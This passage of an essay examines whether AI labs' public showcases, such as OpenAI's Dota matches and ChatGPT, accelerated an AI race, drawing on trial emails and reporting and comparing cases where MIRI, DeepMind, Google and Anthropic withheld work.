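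Brockman replied that night with a plan for OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and to build its own AI hardware and a massive data center. In the same email, he made public demonstrations part of the software team's job and counted AlphaZero and the Dota bot as the only two major ones of the past five years. He concluded that "we benchmark well on this axis," using public demonstrations to compare OpenAI with DeepMind.

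In the same email, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". This took some nerve, because he was writing to Musk, who had just demanded that OpenAI catch up with Google. But Brockman made the point in a section about keeping the "moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and he described this outlook as one that OpenAI needed "to communicate". He may have believed it and also seen that it was good for OpenAI's reputation.

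Brockman did not consider whether demonstrations might bring a "down-to-the-wire" race closer. The phrase suggests that, like the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, he was thinking of the last stretch before AGI. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he was right on both counts, OpenAI could compete hard in 2018 and still have its safety methods ready in time. But his safety forecast was much too optimistic, and he overlooked how early competition helps determine how many labs are close together at the end.

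The rivalry extended even to the Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together to discuss responsible practices and so might have helped the labs trust each other. Brockman recommended the partnership's head for OpenAI's board, but told Musk that Hassabis had originally created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman may have been playing to Musk's dislike of Hassabis.

An hour after Brockman's reply, Karpathy sent Musk his own assessment. He thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He wrote that if OpenAI kept publishing its research anyway, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale "for free". Sutskever had told Musk of one such case six months earlier, reporting as an achievement that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to do parkour.

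Of everyone in these emails, Karpathy came closest to arguing for silence. But he was writing about published methods, and a match reveals much less about a lab's methods than a paper does. He was also worried about helping Google, not about a race that would make every lab less careful. His remedy was more money, and he wanted OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would have suited both his employer and Musk. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI early the next morning and called it "exactly right".

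### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did think about what its rivals could learn from the Dota project. In their live coverage of the trial, Lopatto and Lawler (2026) report Brockman's testimony that OpenAI decided not to publish the technology partly because DeepMind was working on something similar with another game but "had nothing" yet. OpenAI therefore withheld what DeepMind could use most easily, but still showed the bot to a stadium audience. Brockman was recalling a decision from almost nine years earlier, and a lab that simply wanted to stay ahead would also have withheld the technology. Even so, his testimony is some evidence that OpenAI considered how its disclosures would affect competitors.

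In July 2017 OpenAI's leaders discussed both an AI race and the coming Dota match, apparently without connecting the two. On July 13 they met Musk to plan the announcement of the Dota result. Eight days later, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. In the text OpenAI released, Brockman agreed completely and answered with his for-profit plan, adding that OpenAI should eventually become a government project. Neither Musk nor Brockman suggested publicizing less of what OpenAI could do, though the end of Brockman's reply is blacked out. The bot played Dendi on stage three weeks later.

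OpenAI consulted its safety staff about at least one other big public decision. In January 2018, when it was considering selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, Altman told Musk that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects, and that he would ask the rest of the staff for their views. OpenAI had dropped the idea by late March. No released document describes a similar consultation before a Dota match, though the lawyers had little reason to release one.

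### What worried the staff

On February 16, 2018, Zilis told Musk there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". It is one of the few messages in which anyone proposed slowing AI development, and she wanted to slow only a competitor. Musk doubted he could do much and suggested talking by phone.

Four days later, Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff and told them he would pursue AGI at Tesla. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described the meeting at the trial. Local News Matters reports that several members of the safety staff asked Musk what would happen if he started a race. Achiam said Musk's plan seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless" (Lopatto, 2026). When Achiam told him so, in front of 50 or 60 people, Musk called him a jackass.

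The story was convenient for OpenAI in court, but the trophy is strong evidence that the argument took place. OpenAI's staff understood the danger of a race and were willing to raise it with the lab's most important donor. But they were objecting to Musk's speed rather than to publicity. Brockman testified that Musk intended to keep the work at Tesla secret.

On April 23, after talking to Altman, Zilis wrote to Musk that the five-a-side Dota program was doing better than expected. Its rapid improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. This account is third-hand, since Zilis was repeating what Altman had said about his staff. Altman still wanted Musk's interest and may have exaggerated the alarm.

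If the note is accurate, people at OpenAI thought their Dota results were important news about AGI, and a rival might have concluded the same from them. Two months later, OpenAI announced the program and its plan to challenge professionals at The International. A lab mainly worried about a race had good reason to keep such results secret. But staff who expected AGI soon could also have concluded that OpenAI needed money sooner. In the same update, Zilis reported that Altman wanted to start the first round of investment within four to six weeks.

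According to *Book Review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT, its last showcase of the period, hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. If Mallaby's account is right, this is the clearest case of a rival affecting a lab's decision.

### The argument that a careful lab must lead

OpenAI's leaders could consistently fear a race and still want publicity if they accepted the following argument. None of them seems to have written it out in full, but its parts are scattered through their emails and the charter:

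1. Someone will build AGI whatever any one lab does.
2. It would be better for a careful lab to lead.
3. A lab needs the best researchers and a great deal of money to lead.
4. Researchers and funders are drawn to labs with visible results.

A careful lab should therefore show people what its systems can do.

In May 2015, Altman already thought that AI development almost certainly couldn't be stopped. Even if he was right, people might still be able to affect how soon AGI arrives and how many labs compete to build it. *Book Review* questions whether a race was inevitable, and points out that countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can monitor AI research, but it suggests that Altman gave up on cooperation quickly.

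If a careful lab should lead, someone has to judge which lab is careful. Altman originally wanted "someone other than Google" to lead, a much lower standard. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he might become a dictator if he controlled AGI, and told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment. If OpenAI's founders doubted one another this much, outsiders had little reason to be confident that OpenAI should lead. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If nobody can control the first AGI, the lab that builds it will suffer along with everyone else.

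The need for money is the hardest part of the argument to dispute. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. But he warned that investors might "exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". A lab may therefore become less careful while raising the money it needs to lead.

Labs can attract that money by talking to potential funders as well as by showing visible results. Brockman wrote in his email that he and Sutskever were winning over potential funders in conversation. The Dota match may have made people more willing to listen, though.

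The argument also leaves out rivals' reactions. Suppose a careful lab expects to build AGI in ten years and its closest rival in eleven. A showcase raises enough money for the lab to finish two years sooner. If it also speeds up the rival by two years, the lab keeps its one-year lead, but everyone has two fewer years to learn how to make AGI safe. If the rival speeds up by three years, the lab loses its lead as well. The lab should stage the showcase only if it expects to gain more than its rivals, and by enough to make up for the lost time. Nobody at OpenAI made this comparison in the released emails.

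Every lab can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, their gains can cancel out while AGI still arrives sooner. In February 2018 Musk made much the same case for Tesla. He was afraid another company would build AGI first and misuse it, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and OpenAI's staff told him that his plan was reckless. Hassabis had been just as angry when OpenAI entered the field. People at both labs recognized the danger of a new competitor more easily when someone else was starting it. This is a serious weakness in the argument, but OpenAI's leaders may still have been sincere, since people often believe arguments that favor them.

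### Records that could settle it

OpenAI's board minutes might show whether its directors discussed how public demonstrations would affect a race. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the lab's bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". If OpenAI adopted this rule, the minutes could show whether the board applied it to GPT-2 or GPT-3. They might contain less about the Dota matches, because OpenAI could play those without releasing the technology.

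Reviews written before each launch would be more useful, especially if they listed reasons not to go ahead. For DeepMind, the most relevant documents would be the 2015 safety board's papers and Google's correspondence about the match in Seoul. A memo that predicted rivals' reactions and still recommended a match would show that the lab knowingly accepted the risk. Lawyers could also question Brockman and Hassabis under oath about whether anyone objected to a match because of its effect on competitors, and how they responded.

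Some of the discussion was probably never written down. Musk moved the conversation about slowing Hassabis to the phone, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he preferred not to discuss fundraising or hardware by email. One reader of the email compilation argued in the comments that people at this level never meet to weigh such considerations rationally. Another called this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. This suggests that they knew the arguments about dangerous AI, but it doesn't show that they applied them to a video game match.

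An unredacted copy of Brockman's message about the July 13, 2017 meeting would be a good place to start, because the redacted words come right after he describes how OpenAI might announce the Dota result.

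## Could a lab have stayed quiet?

The argument that a careful lab has to lead assumes that a quiet lab would have run short of staff and money. Several organizations held something back between 2018 and 2022, so there is some evidence on whether that is true. They kept quiet about different things, and their reasons often had little to do with a race.

| Organization | What it withheld | For how long | Main reason it gave |
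|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Most of its new research | From 2018, with no end date | Faster research, and fear of helping others build AGI |
| DeepMind | All news of its language model Gopher | About a year, until December 2021 | Apparently none in public |
| Google | Public use of its chatbot LaMDA | May 2021 to March 2023, apart from a limited trial | Safety, fairness and reputation |
| Anthropic | Its chatbot Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023, apart from tests with partners | Safety research, and later avoiding a race |

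GPT-2 is not in the table because OpenAI publicized the model while withholding it.

### A research group stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went furthest in withholding its research. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because doing so would help safety. One of MIRI's researchers later talked Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2.

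Soares, who ran MIRI, could not tell in advance whether its ideas would speed up AI. Some mathematics makes computing more reliable without making it faster, but probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning. He therefore favored long delays before publishing. Apart from any concern about rivals, he thought half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to write up. MIRI's researchers had also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they did not first have to ask whether an idea was dangerous.

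He expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to attract and judge recruits, get criticism from other scientists, and persuade donors to support work they could not see. He wrote that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for these reasons, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint. A new lab without a reputation or savings could not have reasoned this way.

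The early results were not bad. Four days after the announcement, MIRI (2018) was raising money again. It collected $946,981 from 345 donors, nearly twice its first target but short of its second, $1.2 million. In its review of the year, MIRI said its recruiting was increasingly paying off and that it expected to hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. But donors and recruits had known MIRI for years, so a few months of secrecy were unlikely to deter many of them.

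Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, as welcoming MIRI's secrecy policy, if only because it would generate "data for the community" about what happens when a lab stops sharing its work. That data turned out to be hard to use, partly because MIRI needed mathematicians and programmers, not thousands of chips, and so never had to impress a company like Microsoft. MIRI's leaders later concluded that their technical research had failed, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* set out a new focus on policy and outreach, which depend on public attention. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it did deprive MIRI of some outside criticism.

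### DeepMind and Google hold back language models

DeepMind trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, in late 2020 but published nothing about it until December 2021. Gopher was larger than GPT-3 and beat earlier models on most tests. DeepMind also released a long paper on the risks of language models that month, so it may have spent part of the year studying those risks. It may also have wanted to finish its analysis or protect a lead. Without a public explanation from the time, the delay is weak evidence that DeepMind was worried about a race.

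The delay probably did little to slow rivals. In October 2021 Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a model nearly twice Gopher's size. Five months later, DeepMind published its work on Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters that performed better because DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text. The work corrected the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on how to divide a compute budget, and any competitor could use the correction immediately. After delaying news of a capability, DeepMind had published a better method, which was the kind of disclosure that had worried Bostrom most.

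Google did almost the reverse with LaMDA. Sundar Pichai demonstrated the chatbot at a conference in May 2021, where it spoke as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google also published a paper on how LaMDA worked, but did not let the public use the chatbot. Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to release it. According to the Wall Street Journal in 2023, executives refused, at least once saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

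Google disclosed what LaMDA could do and how it worked, and withheld only the use of the chatbot. A company afraid of encouraging rivals would have hidden what LaMDA could do, and one protecting trade secrets, as Apple did until 2016, would have hidden how it worked. If the public used the chatbot, its mistakes would embarrass Google and perhaps lead to lawsuits. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up.

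This fear was reasonable. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's LaMDA-based chatbot, included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But caution was also expensive. De Freitas and Shazeer had left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring them back.

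### Anthropic keeps Claude to itself

Anthropic's decision about Claude is the most useful case because its chief executive has said that he was trying to avoid a race. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022, gave priority to using it for safety research, and began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The essay also says that Anthropic generally did not publish research on making AI more capable. Unlike OpenAI's charter, it mentions demonstrations too, saying that Anthropic aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" even when it published nothing.

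Singh's *Anthropic* describes some of the company's roughly 50 employees arguing that summer that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Dario Amodei told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic* that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". According to NDTV, he said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried about setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

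All these explanations came after ChatGPT's success, when a principled reason would have sounded better than admitting a missed opportunity. But Anthropic's behavior was consistent with worry about starting a race. It kept Claude private when a release would have shown the public something new, and released it when there was much less new to show.

Money may also have affected both decisions. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it could afford to wait. FTX went bankrupt that November. One reader of *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum version of the essay, recalled that Claude's limited deployment began about two months after the bankruptcy and a month before an investment from Google. Another reader thought deploying Claude would only worsen the arms race, and that if Anthropic was doing it to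 pay for safety research, it should say so.

### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

OpenAI was working on assistants too, and had considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors about Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. Four people gave this account to Reuters, whose story appears in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. One of them recalled, "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

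Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a reprinted *New York Times* column from early 2023, also describes a two-week deadline. It reports that some executives feared rivals would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and hoped feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. It does not name Anthropic as the reason for the deadline. Both accounts rely on anonymous insiders, but they appeared more than three years apart and agree on the deadline and the fear of rivals, so those two points are fairly well established.

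The rumor was right that Anthropic had a chatbot, but in Mallaby's account Anthropic was not about to release it. Anthropic does not seem to have announced its decision to wait, so OpenAI had to guess. If Anthropic had said publicly that it was holding back a powerful chatbot, OpenAI might have felt less rushed. But every lab would also have learned that such a chatbot was possible, and as OpenAI had found with GPT-2, withholding a model can make people more eager to copy it. A private promise to OpenAI would have avoided this, if OpenAI had believed it. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders, so the two companies would have found it hard to make such a deal.

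Amodei thinks the world "gained a few months" from Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. By Perrigo's account, Anthropic could have released Claude about three months before ChatGPT appeared. But if OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March 2023, the rumor about Anthropic's chatbot brought ChatGPT's launch forward by more than three months. The rumor may therefore have roughly canceled out the delay. These figures are rough, because Anthropic might have taken longer to prepare a product and OpenAI might have changed its plans anyway.

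Amodei has compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. The comparison fits the rewards that ChatGPT brought OpenAI, but it fits OpenAI's thinking less well. A player in the dilemma betrays the other regardless of what he expects the other to do, while OpenAI hurried because of what it expected Anthropic to do. Better information about Anthropic's plans might therefore have delayed ChatGPT a little, though OpenAI already wanted to launch a chatbot within months.

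OpenAI does not seem to have expected ChatGPT to be a sensation. Some employees thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and Altman called the release a "research preview". Two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to testimony that GeekWire reviewed. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman said they had been discussing a chat product for months, but admitted he probably had not emailed the board about this release.

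Altman then tried to limit the publicity. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached 2 million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. According to the *Times* column, Altman worried that too much hype might provoke regulators or raise expectations for later products, which are ordinary business concerns. By then, rivals could see how popular ChatGPT was. Google declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products. It had kept LaMDA from the public to protect its reputation, but once OpenAI had a popular chatbot, not having one also put Google's reputation at risk.

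### What waiting cost Anthropic

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. According to Perrigo, the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars. Reuters estimated that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

Anthropic did catch up, however. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that by October it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models. A lab could evidently keep its best model from the public for most of a year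 and still end up in the lead.

Waiting also improved Anthropic's reputation. Many people working on AI safety saw it as a sign that the company cared more about safety than about money and fame. In 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that contrasted Anthropic's delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Anthropic got this credit only because people eventually heard about the delay.

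Anthropic's recovery is weaker evidence that all the labs could have kept quiet. Investors and customers had learned from ChatGPT that there was a huge market for chatbots, and Anthropic raised most of its money after that. If OpenAI had waited too, Anthropic would have kept its chance at the consumer lead, but investors might have been much less eager. Everyone would also have had more time for safety work, which was the purpose of waiting. One company's success is also little evidence of how often a quiet lab would fail, since people rarely hear about labs that ran out of money before showing anyone what they had built.

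Anthropic did not stay so restrained either. In 2023 a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, another forum version of the essay, recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up a race. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that the company gradually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. In his view, people who believe their lab is better than its rivals can easily justify compromises that keep it ahead. He joined in October 2024, so he did not see the first part of this change himself.

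Amodei described the 2022 situation as a "one-time overhang", meaning a temporary lead that others did not yet know about. Anthropic nevertheless later delayed another model, Mythos, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*), but by then the company was much richer and Mythos was already famous. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making clear to investors that the company will not slow frontier AI development by itself.

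### Karnofsky's advice to avoid hype

In February 2023, with ChatGPT in the headlines, Holden Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. He was a leader of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million. He argued that the world was not ready for very powerful AI and would be better off if it took longer to arrive, so labs should by default put out as few flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers as possible. He accepted that this was a difficult trade-off, because labs also need to recruit and raise money.

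Some people thought it was already too late to avoid hype. Karnofsky replied that the public moves on quickly, that AI could still surprise people with many new abilities, and that investment could rise much further. He was right about investment, as Anthropic's fundraising alone shows. So a lab that stayed quiet in early 2023 might still have made some difference, although it would have been competing with OpenAI for the same investors.

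Others defended hype because it helps society see what is coming. Karnofsky feared that people would miss the dangers of AI, which are hard to understand, and conclude instead that AI is powerful and that people like them should build it. Musk had reacted to DeepMind in much this way. Still, the defenders of hype were partly right. ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and he testified about them to the Senate in July 2023. Officials had paid far less attention after GPT-2. But ChatGPT also drew in Google and many investors within weeks, much faster than any government could pass a law.

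Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. His advice also fitted what Anthropic said about its own policy the following month. This is a reason for some caution about his judgment of particular companies. But his argument applied to Anthropic too, and the company launched Claude to the public three weeks after he made that argument.

### Showing people and machines together

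A lab that needed publicity could still choose what to show. Microsoft's marketing staff took Nadella's guidance against "machines beating humans" to rule out promoting that theme at all, but the emails in PC Gamer suggest the worry was about Microsoft's image. Nobody in the emails argued that a match might encourage a race.

Horvitz, also at Microsoft, proposed a different showcase. He suggested steering some of OpenAI's work, even in Dota, toward collaboration between people and AI, with the aim of "extending human intellect". GeekWire reports that he raised the idea with Brockman in a friendly call but did not sense much interest.

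Rivals would still have learned from such a demonstration roughly how good OpenAI's methods were. It might have attracted fewer rivals, but also fewer recruits and funders, because a champion's defeat makes a simpler and more dramatic news story than a successful partnership. AlphaFold later became famous without defeating a person, but its fame came from a major scientific advance, which a lab cannot produce on demand.

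People and AI programs could at least be partners in games. DeepMind had professionals play Go alongside AlphaGo at Wuzhen in 2017, and OpenAI put people and its program on the same Dota teams at its April 2019 event. Both labs held these games as side events to a match against a champion.
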